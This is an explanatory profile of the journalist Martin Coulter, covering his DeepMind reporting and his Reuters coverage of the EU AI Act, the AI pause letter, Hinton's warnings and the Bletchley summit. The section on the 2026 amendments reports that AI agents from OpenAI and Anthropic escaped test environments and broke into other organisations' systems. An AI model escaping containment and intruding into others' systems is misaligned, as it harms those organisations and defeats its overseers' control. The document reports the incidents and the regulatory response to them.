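# Martin Coulter: his career in technology journalism and his AI reporting at Reuters

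## Who Martin Coulter is and his work before Reuters

Martin Coulter is a London-based technology journalist and the news editor of Sifted, which covers European startups and their investors. The festival SXSW London listed him as Sifted's news editor for a session on 4 June 2026. His connection with artificial intelligence comes mainly from an earlier job at the news agency Reuters. *Reuters hires Coulter to cover European tech* (Roush, 2022) announced his hiring on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of his work at Reuters came to focus on AI regulation and warnings about AI's dangers, and outlets that buy Reuters copy also ran his stories.

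### How a news agency works

Reuters is a news agency, so it sells its reports to other outlets, which republish them. It also runs its own website, but much of its audience sees its work elsewhere, often without noticing the source.

Some of Coulter's stories appear on more than one site. Prowly, a database that publicists use to find reporters, lists his article about a cryptocurrency storage device three times, once on Reuters' site and twice on Yahoo's. The device was launched by Tony Fadell, the former Apple executive who oversaw the design of the iPod. Another story, about companies preparing to compete with Apple's App Store because European Union law was about to force Apple to allow rival stores on its devices, ran on Reuters' site, Yahoo Finance and ITnews in Australia. Yahoo Finance's headline was marked "CORRECTED", but the ITnews headline was not. A search for Coulter's name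 may therefore return several copies of the same story, and an early copy may still contain a mistake that Reuters has since corrected.

Coulter's beat at Reuters, the subject he was assigned or came to cover regularly, was European technology. A reporter's beat and current events largely determine what the reporter writes about.

A byline names a story's author or authors. Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the agency's rulebook for its journalists, permits a byline only from a place where the reporter was present, though a colleague at a desk may have written up that reporter's material. Other contributors are listed at the end with their locations, and the editors are usually named there too, so a short news report can be the work of four or five people.

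The Trust Principles, five commitments that date from 1941, rank above the rulebook. In *Factbox*, a Reuters explainer that the Fiscal Times republished, Kelly links their origin to wartime threats of censorship and propaganda. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, no single interest, group or faction may ever control Reuters, and the company must preserve its "integrity, independence, and freedom from bias". It must also supply reliable news to its subscribers, including businesses, governments and the media. The remaining two principles concern the company's other customers and the growth of its business.

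A separate body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, has guarded these commitments since Reuters became a public company in 1984. Its 14 to 18 trustees must consent to any sale of the news business, and the body has extra voting rights if someone tries to take control of the parent company. These powers protect the agency against a bad owner but do little to check individual articles, for which the rulebook matters more.

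Reuters tells its journalists to keep unattributed opinion out of news stories, to seek comment from the people they write about and to talk to every side of a dispute. It prefers named sources but accepts unnamed ones when they have information of market or public interest that nobody will give on the record. Reporters are asked to weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and a story that relies on a single anonymous source needs special authorisation. Reporters may not show a story to sources for approval before publication, and when they investigate on their own initiative, they should try to disprove the story as well as prove it. Individual articles may fall short of these rules.

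Coulter's Reuters byline therefore shows what he covered but not what he believes. If he quotes a scientist who fears that AI will end in catastrophe, the quotation doesn't show whether he agrees. A reporter who shared that fear and one who thought it overblown could both have written the same article, and should have if the scientist's warning was news. Deciding whom to call and which quotation goes near the top does take judgement, but at an agency a co-author or an editor may have made those choices, and the finished text seldom shows who did. Evidence of Coulter's own opinions has to come from places where he speaks for himself.

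### Education and early posts

Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, gave the fullest list of Coulter's early jobs when it reported that Business Insider had hired him. He has a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations from the University of Cambridge. He interned on the features desks of Trinity Mirror, which then published the *Daily Mirror*; News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*; and the *New Statesman*, a weekly political magazine. He also freelanced.

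His first reporting jobs were in general news, at Express Newspapers, the *Evening Standard* in London and Archant, a publisher of local and regional papers. The notice lists them in that order, without dates. If it starts with the most recent, as CVs usually do, he began in the regional press and moved to the nationals. He began covering technology as a reporter at the *Financial Times*, his last job before joining Business Insider in London.

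Coulter probably joined Insider around late 2019, since Roush wrote at the end of October 2022 that Coulter had mainly covered Google there "for the past three years". (Business Insider called itself Insider for part of this period.) Roush also wrote that Coulter had recently completed a master's degree in international relations at SOAS, a college of the University of London, so he finished it while working as a technology reporter or very shortly afterwards.

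Profiles of Coulter differ in small ways. Only Roush connects him with *The Guardian*. The earlier notice on the same website, SXSW London's profile, and the notice Talking Biz News ran when Sifted hired him all omit that paper. The accounts are compatible, since Roush wrote only that Coulter's work had "appeared in" *The Guardian*, and a freelance can publish in a paper without holding a post there. That phrase is not enough evidence to call him a former *Guardian* reporter. Prowly's entry is less reliable about Coulter himself than about his articles. It places him in the United States and still calls him a Business Insider reporter, even though it lists his stories for Reuters.

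### Google and the cloud business at Business Insider

At Business Insider, Coulter mainly covered Google, and he wrote often about Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and storage to other companies. One story in Prowly's list reported that senior people were leaving the division, which was growing fast at the time. Employees blamed a change of strategy, and insiders said a clash between the division's culture and the wider company's was driving vice-presidents to quit. A related story reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's competing cloud business, had hired away Google Cloud's telecoms chief in Europe. Three other senior cloud managers there had left within a few months of one another the year before.

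It is easier to check that a manager has left than to establish why. The reason given here came from people inside the company, who may have had their own objections to the new strategy. Cloud companies were also competing hard for experienced staff, which could explain at least some of the departures. Coulter's careers guides for Business Insider suggest this, reporting base salaries of up to $185,000 for people selling cloud services and more than $200,000 for some engineers.

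The rest of the list is ordinary business journalism. Coulter wrote repeatedly about pitch decks, the slides startups show investors to raise money. One article went through the 19 slides that Pyramid Analytics, a data company, had used to raise $120 million. Another went through the 35 slides of Twilio, a cloud company that was then cutting about 800 jobs. He also covered a $24 million funding round for Logically, a startup that tries to fight misinformation and whose backers included Amazon. AI appears in these headlines as something companies build or sell, and none of them concerns its long-term dangers.

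### The allegations about DeepMind's co-founder

Coulter's best-known story at Insider was about how a manager had treated his staff at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014. Mustafa Suleyman, one of its three founders, ran the division that looked for practical uses of its research in fields such as health and energy. He was also one of DeepMind's public faces, and spoke to officials about the ethical limits that AI would need.

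Other outlets reported the early part of the story. In August 2019, Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reported that DeepMind had put Suleyman on leave after controversy over some of his projects. A company spokeswoman said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". He moved to a policy job at Google at the end of the year. In January 2021, Rob Copeland of the *Wall Street Journal* reported on complaints that Suleyman had bullied employees, and CNBC reported the next day that a law firm had investigated his management style.

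Insider published its account on 3 August 2021. According to Tech Brew's summary the next day, *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him* (2021), employees alleged a years-long pattern of bullying and public humiliation. One former employee told Insider that Suleyman used to say "I crush people". At least two incidents reportedly ended in confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each. Insider also reported that, after his leave, Google made Suleyman its vice-president for AI policy, a position close to the top of the company, and he gained a seat on the council that reviewed its sensitive uses of advanced technology.

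Tech Brew contrasted the affair with Google's quick dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's AI ethics team, after they questioned its work on large language models in their research.

Six days after the main story, Coulter and his colleague Hugh Langley published an email that DeepMind's leaders had sent to staff after news of the investigation broke. The leaders acknowledged in the email that Suleyman's management style "fell short" of the standard they expected. Roush later wrote that Coulter had revealed allegations of bullying inside DeepMind. Coulter did reveal details of the allegations, but the *Journal* had already reported that complaints existed.

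Suleyman had publicly apologised for his management style in January 2021, when the first reports of the complaints appeared. He spoke about them again in early 2022, when he left Google for the investment firm Greylock and gave a recorded interview to one of its partners, Reid Hoffman. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* quoted him as saying "I really screwed up." He called himself "very demanding and pretty relentless", said his unreasonable expectations had made "a very rough environment for some people", and apologised for the hurt.

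The general charge against Suleyman is fairly well supported. DeepMind's leaders conceded in writing to their staff that he had managed people badly, and he said much the same in public. The evidence for the specific allegations is weaker. The settlements were confidential, and a settlement need not involve any admission. The line about crushing people is one former employee's recollection. In the remarks Silicon UK quoted, Suleyman admitted to harshness but did not mention settlements or use the word bullying, so they cannot confirm each incident employees described to Insider. He has since become chief executive of Microsoft AI.

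The episode is also a fair example of why reporters use unnamed sources. In 2019 a DeepMind spokeswoman's on-the-record explanation left out the complaints. The fuller account came from current and former employees and a leaked internal email.

A separate case at DeepMind is easy to confuse with this one. The *Financial Times* broke that story in March 2022, more than two years after Coulter had left the paper. It reported that several former employees accused DeepMind of mishandling serious allegations of sexual assault, harassment and bullying, as Fortune (2022) recounted. A woman the newspaper called Julia had complained in December 2019 that a senior researcher had sexually assaulted her twice. According to the columnist Parmy Olson, she also alleged that DeepMind had threatened her with disciplinary action if she discussed her complaint with colleagues, and that the man won a promotion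 and a company award while it was pending. DeepMind replied that it "could have communicated better throughout the grievance process", and attributed the delays partly to the pandemic and to the availability of the people involved.

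## How his Reuters work came to centre on AI regulation

Reuters hired Coulter to cover European technology, not artificial intelligence specifically. When Roush announced the hire in October 2022, he mentioned AI only in connection with Coulter's old stories about DeepMind. But the European Union was then partway through writing a law on AI, and covering that law was part of the European technology beat.

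One of his first AI stories at the agency was about a mistake in a Google advertisement. In the short video, Google's new chatbot, Bard, suggested discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope that a nine-year-old might enjoy. Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. According to Reuters' *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad*, published on 8 February 2023, the agency was the first to point out the error. Coulter is credited as the reporter, with two colleagues contributing, but the credits don't show who spotted the mistake.

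Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value that day. Coulter and Bensinger's later version of the story, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall to a disappointing Google event as well as the video. Microsoft had also shown off a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's abilities the day before. The wrong answer probably caused only part of the fall.

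From March 2023, Coulter reported regularly on the AI Act, the law the EU was writing. He covered lawmakers' disagreements that month and their rush to redraft the bill in April. In December he shared the byline on a story about the provisional deal between Parliament and national governments.

### Counting the bylines

The Japan Times and Insurance Journal, which republish Reuters stories, each list ten stories on their author pages for Coulter. One story, about Americans using ChatGPT at work, is on both pages, so there are 19 distinct stories, dated from February 2023 to October 2024. Fifteen are about AI, and ten of those are about its regulation or risks.

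| Subject | Stories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Divided lawmakers, the redrafting, a committee vote, the provisional deal, the next steps after the deal, a compliance test | 6 |
| Warnings about AI and talks on its safety | The pause letter, the Hinton interview, a statement on extinction risk, the UK summit | 4 |
| AI in business and at work | Bard's error, ChatGPT in US workplaces, advertising, drug trials, competition for AI staff | 5 |
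| Other subjects | The Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the UK's Online Safety Act, an insurance startup | 4 |

Editors at the two outlets chose these stories for their own readers, so they are not a representative sample of his work. Insurers care about new legal liabilities, and six of Insurance Journal's ten stories concern AI regulation or risk, compared with four of ten in The Japan Times, a general newspaper. Neither page includes anything from his first three months in the job, or his September 2024 article on lobbying over the AI Act, one of his more substantial pieces on the law. The count is good evidence that AI regulation and risk became a large part of his work, but it doesn't establish the exact share.

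Nine of the ten stories on regulation and risk date from 2023, when the EU was negotiating the AI Act and public alarm about AI was growing. Three of the four stories on other subjects are also about regulation, so Coulter's subject was arguably the regulation of technology companies, with AI the part he covered most. The Digital Services Act governs how large online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, while the Digital Markets Act restrains "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple and Google that control access to digital markets. The Online Safety Act regulates social media in Britain, and Coulter reported in August 2024 that the government was considering changes to it after a week of far-right riots.

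He often worked with the same two colleagues. Supantha Mukherjee, who reported from Stockholm, shared four of the ten bylines on Insurance Journal's page, and Foo Yun Chee shared three, all on the AI Act. Coulter wrote five of the ten alone.

### What the AI Act does

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages.

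The European Commission originally planned to regulate AI according to what people use it for. Its official guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, are legal but must meet demanding requirements. The third level mainly involves disclosure requirements, such as making chatbots tell users that they are machines. The Act places no new requirements on most other AI.

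ChatGPT did not fit this scheme well, because the same model can write a limerick or rank job applicants. Parliament and the Council therefore added a chapter on models that can be used for many tasks, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models" and earlier drafts called "foundation models". Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Makers of the most advanced models must also deal with larger dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

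The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice tells companies how they can comply. Coulter's three most detailed stories on the law all concern general-purpose models. They cover how the rules for these models came about, how strict the code would be, and how well existing models might comply.

### Eleven days of drafting

In March 2023 the European Parliament seemed deadlocked over the AI Act. Reuters reported, in a story that The Japan Times lists under Coulter's name, that members had hoped to settle their position in February, but a five-hour meeting on the 13th ended without agreement. They had more than 3,000 amendments to work through. Technology companies were lobbying to keep their products out of the high-risk category, and some wanted to decide for themselves whether the Act applied to them.

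On 28 April, Coulter and Mukherjee described how a small group of EU lawmakers had written new rules for generative AI in 11 days. Their article, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, drew on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the discussions.

The account begins by describing how little attention the subject had received. The Commission's 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once. Dragos Tudorache, a Romanian member who was leading the work with Brando Benifei of Italy, had told Reuters in February that the bill would not cover generative AI in depth. He worried more about data security than humanlike machines: "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator."

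On 17 April the dozen members drafting the bill signed an open letter agreeing with parts of the recent pause letter and calling for a world summit on advanced AI. The same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies disclose any copyrighted material used to train generative AI. Four people who were at the meetings told Reuters about the proposal on condition of anonymity and said it won support across the parties.

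Axel Voss, a conservative member, wanted to go further and require companies to get permission from rights holders before using their work. His colleagues rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry. Disclosure would let an author find out that a company had used a book, and perhaps sue, whereas Voss's rule would have let the author refuse beforehand. But under his rule, a company training on a large part of the internet would have had to find and negotiate with a huge number of rights holders.

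The group spent the next week on the details and had a new draft by 27 April. The draft left ChatGPT out of the high-risk category, although some people inside and outside Parliament had wanted it included. Tudorache said he was "positively surprised on how we converged rather easily".

Six sources is a solid number for a story about closed meetings, and the February interview let the reporters document Tudorache's change of mind in his own words. But most of the sources had helped write the text, and people who have just finished a negotiation have an incentive to describe it as quick and harmonious. The harmony was also limited to Parliament, as national governments had yet to negotiate. Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) reported in *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* that the final round in December took nearly 15 hours.

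The disclosure idea survived in the final law in a different form. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that companies must adopt a copyright policy and publish "sufficiently detailed summaries" of the content used to train their models. The summary is broader than the April proposal because it covers training content in general, not only copyrighted works, but it is less exact because it need not name every book or photograph. Voss's permission rule did not become law. Instead, rights holders can formally opt out of having their work mined for data, and a company's copyright policy must respect that choice. Owners who do not opt out get no such protection.

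The lawyers who told Reuters the law would take years were right. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026.

### Lobbying over the code of practice

The duty to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary left room for argument over how much detail was enough. By September 2024 that argument had moved to the code of practice, and Coulter described what each side wanted from it in *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act*. The EU had invited outsiders to help write the code and received nearly 1,000 applications. Google applied, as did several non-profits, including Access Now and the Mozilla Foundation. An unnamed source said OpenAI had also applied.

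The companies objected mainly that rigid rules would slow them down and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, said a code that was too narrow or specific would make it hard to keep innovating. Some business leaders wanted the training summaries to contain very little detail, because a full description of a model's data could help a competitor copy it. Allied for Startups, a network of trade organisations speaking for smaller European companies, wanted obligations that startups could manage.

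Critics thought the companies were using these arguments to avoid scrutiny. Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla said they were "going out of their way to avoid transparency", and warned against letting the biggest developers weaken the Act while officials were spelling out its duties. Without a reasonably informative summary, copyright holders might also never learn that they had a claim.

Both sides had a point about the summaries. A list of sources can reveal commercially useful information, and a vague paragraph about "publicly available data" would be useless to an author. The article was less convincing about the lobbying. The accusation in its headline was that technology giants were trying to dilute the law, but the evidence about individual giants was mostly that they had applied to join a drafting process open to everyone. The demand for scant summaries came from unnamed "business leaders",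 and Coulter cited no leaked letter or proposed amendment.

Stronger support came later, while the code was still in draft. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, published an investigation concluding that large technology companies had lobbied the Commission to weaken the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quoted their finding that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The two groups were not neutral either, but their conclusion fits Coulter's account. It is still harder to show which words in the code changed because of the lobbying than to show that it happened.

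The third draft of the code was due on 17 February 2025 but appeared on 11 March, according to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025). The Commission published the finished code in July, only weeks before the duties began to apply. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Most of the relevant makers of the most advanced models have signed the code and are implementing it, according to the European Commission. A company that doesn't sign can comply with the law in another way, Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its researchers updated in October 2026, points out that only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company has complied, so signing the code does not. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write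 such standards for general-purpose models.

### A test of compliance

With no official test available, the Swiss startup LatticeFlow worked with the university ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, to build a tool that scored language models against requirements drawn from the AI Act. Coulter (2024) reported the results on 16 October in *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls*. Reuters labelled the story an exclusive, meaning it claimed that no competitor had the information at publication. The developers announced the tool publicly the same day, so Reuters had early access to a planned launch.

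The tool scored each model between 0 and 1 in dozens of categories, then averaged the scores. Models from Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all averaged 0.75 or more, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus highest at 0.89. But on discriminatory output, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat 0.37. On "prompt hijacking", in which an attacker disguises a malicious instruction as a legitimate one, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.42 and a Mistral model 0.38.

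These figures can show that one model did worse than another on the same test, or that a developer has a weak spot to work on, but not that a model is 46% legal. The Act sets no pass mark on this scale, and the scale depends on how the researchers translated broad legal language into 27 technical benchmarks. Another team could have chosen different benchmarks and produced a different ranking.

Many of the Act's duties for general-purpose models also govern what the company does. Asking a chatbot questions can't establish whether its maker has written adequate documentation or published an honest summary of its training data. INSAIT (2024) acknowledged part of this problem, saying in its announcement that copyright and privacy protection remained difficult to benchmark. Coulter mentioned neither that limitation nor the finding that most models did well at avoiding toxic and harmful content.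 GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were also old by October 2024, and their makers had released better models.

The article reported that Petar Tsankov, LatticeFlow's chief executive, considered the results positive overall. His view is a little at odds with the headline about "pitfalls", though both descriptions are defensible when the averages are high and some individual scores are poor. Tsankov's company stood to gain if developers began to worry about compliance and used its tool.

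Coulter misleadingly wrote that companies breaking the Act would face fines of €35 million or 7% of global turnover, which is the top rate, for banned practices. Makers of general-purpose models, the companies in the story, face at most €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Coulter noted that the Commission cannot verify outside tools, but quoted a spokesperson welcoming the study as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". This response gave LatticeFlow's scores no legal standing.

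### The 2026 changes and the Act today

Coulter had left Reuters by the time the EU moved to amend the law. On 7 May 2026, after nine hours of talks, Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to weaken and delay parts of it. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) attributed the wider push to simplify digital rules to businesses' complaints about red tape and overlapping laws. The EU also had a practical problem, because the organisations writing technical standards for high-risk AI had missed their deadlines. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

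It mainly postpones the high-risk rules. Those for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move to 2 August 2028. The May deal also took machinery out of the Act, on the grounds that other rules already cover it. Some provisions are stricter than before. A ninth banned practice was added in 2026 and took effect on 2 December. It prohibits using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

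The rules for general-purpose models, which Coulter had followed most closely, kept their timetable. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause, and noted that it gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Reactions were similar to the positions taken in the earlier lobbying. The European Consumer Organisation regretted the weaker law, while CCIA, the trade group Coulter had quoted in 2024, said the changes should have gone further. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. That seems largely right for the high-risk rules, because most of the obligations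 remain, with later deadlines.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. One legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the companies' replies.

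## His reporting on warnings about AI risk

In the spring of 2023, while the European Parliament was still arguing over the AI Act, some of the best-known people in AI began to warn that the technology could become catastrophically dangerous. That year Coulter reported on an open letter, an interview, a one-sentence statement and a summit of governments about these dangers. Many of the warnings concerned existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In some stories, Coulter also quoted researchers who thought this talk distracted people from harm that AI was already doing.

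### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers would use the pause to agree on safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm from AI and watermarks to identify synthetic content.

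The letter covered both present and future dangers. Two of its four rhetorical questions were about propaganda and lost jobs, and the other two were about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation.

Coulter was one of four reporters on Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), published on 29 March. By then, the letter calling for the pause had more than 1,000 signatures. The reporters quoted one signatory, Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, who said the letter wasn't perfect "but the spirit is right". They also quoted a critic, Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who thought such statements were meant to stir up hype and saw no "need to pull the handbrake". She wanted AI researchers to be more open about their work instead.

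Two days later Coulter (2023) published a follow-up under his own byline, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute had supported its claim that AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity" with a footnote listing 12 works, and Coulter reported that four experts whose work was on that list had objected. Three of them had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known critique of large language models, so the complaints concerned two of the 12 works.

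Margaret Mitchell, one of the two AI ethics leaders Google had dismissed, told Coulter it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She also thought the letter treated questionable ideas as settled, and so promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

Coulter took the views of her co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, from Twitter. Bender had called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", although she welcomed its question about propaganda.

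Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut did not dismiss existential risk but thought the letter misidentified its source. She had argued in a paper that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter warning about misinformation, given reports that it had increased on Twitter since he bought the company. She added that Twitter's planned charges for research data were already affecting her laboratory's work on misinformation.

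Coulter put the criticism to Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who said both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. Tegmark said of the footnote that citing people meant only that "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. Dan Hendrycks, another researcher on the list and the director of the Center for AI Safety in California, stood by the letter. He thought it sensible to consider events that seem unlikely but would be devastating.

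The Future of Life Institute gave a fuller reply the same day in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It agreed that discrimination, misinformation and damage to jobs were serious present harms, and pointed to its support for the AI Act among other measures. It also explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, saying that the computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This idea was workable, but the institute did not propose a number.

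Tegmark's defence of the footnote was weaker, because the footnote supported a sentence about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", the idea the critics rejected. In a joint statement on 31 March, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors put the phrase in scare quotes and accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They also agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and said they had proposed them in 2021. Coulter's story doesn't mention that agreement, so the two sides look further apart on policy than they were.

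### Musk's money and the correction

Reuters' follow-up initially described the institute as "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", Elon Musk's charity. By 5 April, Reuters had changed the wording to call the foundation "a major donor" and added a correction note at the top. The mistake came from the shared report of 29 March, which had attributed the claim to the European Union's transparency register, a database of organisations that lobby EU institutions.

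The register helps explain the error. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute €3,531,696 in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But the institute received a far larger gift that year from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The institute's *Finances* page calls him "our largest donor by far". InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, cites reports that the gift was worth $665 million in cryptocurrency, which would be roughly 160 times the Musk Foundation's contribution. The list cannot have included Buterin's gift if the Musk Foundation was the largest donor on it.

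The difference mattered because the story might lead readers to suspect Musk's motives. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and the letter called for a halt just after OpenAI had taken the lead. Tegmark told Coulter it was "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down a competitor, and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Readers would have had more reason to doubt this if Musk's foundation had paid for most of the institute's work. A major donor may still have influence, but the institute could afford to lose his money.

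Musk was nonetheless an important supporter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced his 2015 pledge of $10 million to the institute's research programme. The corrected headline still called the campaign "Musk-backed", which is fair for a donor who also signed the letter. But it makes him more prominent than Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two AI scientists the institute said it had consulted while writing the letter.

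The correction did not weaken the experts' case, because their objections to the letter's definitions and priorities did not depend on who paid for it. Uncorrected copies remain online. The Jamaican site Our Today has kept the first version of the follow-up, and the financial site Kitco has a copy of the 29 March report that still includes the word "primarily".

### The Hinton interview

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the technology's risks. Coulter interviewed him on 5 May and wrote the Reuters story alone, under the headline *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent' than climate change*.

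Hinton hedged his comparison, saying that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, which he called "a huge risk too". Part of the difference, for him, was that people know what to do about climate change. If they stop burning carbon, "eventually things will be okay", but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He did not say that AI would probably do more damage than climate change, and the Reuters article gives no probability or date.

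Later in the article, Coulter reported that Hinton disagreed with the pause letter. "It's utterly unrealistic," Hinton said. He believed AI was an existential risk close enough that people should be "working very hard right now" to find out what could be done.

The headline is accurate and keeps Hinton's hedge, but it mentions only his alarm. Someone who read only the headline could easily assume that he supported the pause, since the letter had been the most prominent response to such fears. His disagreement was arguably the more informative part of the interview, because it showed that a scientist could take the danger as seriously as the signatories did and still reject the pause they wanted. The article doesn't explain why he rejected it. The word "unrealistic" refers to whether a pause could happen and leaves open whether he thought one would help.

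Because the story is an interview, it relies almost entirely on Hinton, and no other scientist comments on his comparison with climate change. It also dates the pause letter to April instead of March. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton said in November 2026 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control.

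### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts shared those concerns.

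Reuters (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The center had singled out Meta for not signing. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. The report also contrasted the signature of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with his comments a week earlier, when he called the EU's planned AI law over-regulation and threatened to leave Europe. He backed down within days.

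It is hard to tell how much Coulter contributed to *Top AI CEOs, experts raise 'risk of extinction' from AI* (2023). Insurance Journal credits Supantha Mukherjee and Coulter, in that order. The center's press list credits only Mukherjee, and the dateline is Stockholm, where he worked.

This is the most one-sided of the 2023 stories. It quotes nobody who doubted the statement or disliked its priorities, and it covers privacy violations and misinformation in part of one sentence. It also says that Musk and other signatories of the pause letter were the first to cite potential risks to society. That is wrong. The letter's footnote cites *Stochastic Parrots*, which appeared two years before the letter. A short report on the day of an announcement has little room for debate, but Coulter had interviewed two suitable critics two months before.

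Dori-Hacohen, one of those critics, signed the statement. Signing was consistent with her research, since she had argued that AI could worsen existential threats without becoming as intelligent as a person. Altman signed as well, though he had not signed the pause letter when Reuters first reported on it. The statement did not call for a pause, a law or any other particular measure, so people who disagreed about all of these could support it, and a long list of signatories gave little indication of what governments should do.

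### The summit at Bletchley Park

Governments took up the question on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or failures of control, but the declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". It also calls bias, privacy, fairness and transparency "critically important".

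The countries promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies to deal with them and meet again in 2024. They accepted that national approaches might differ, and the declaration set no binding limits on companies.

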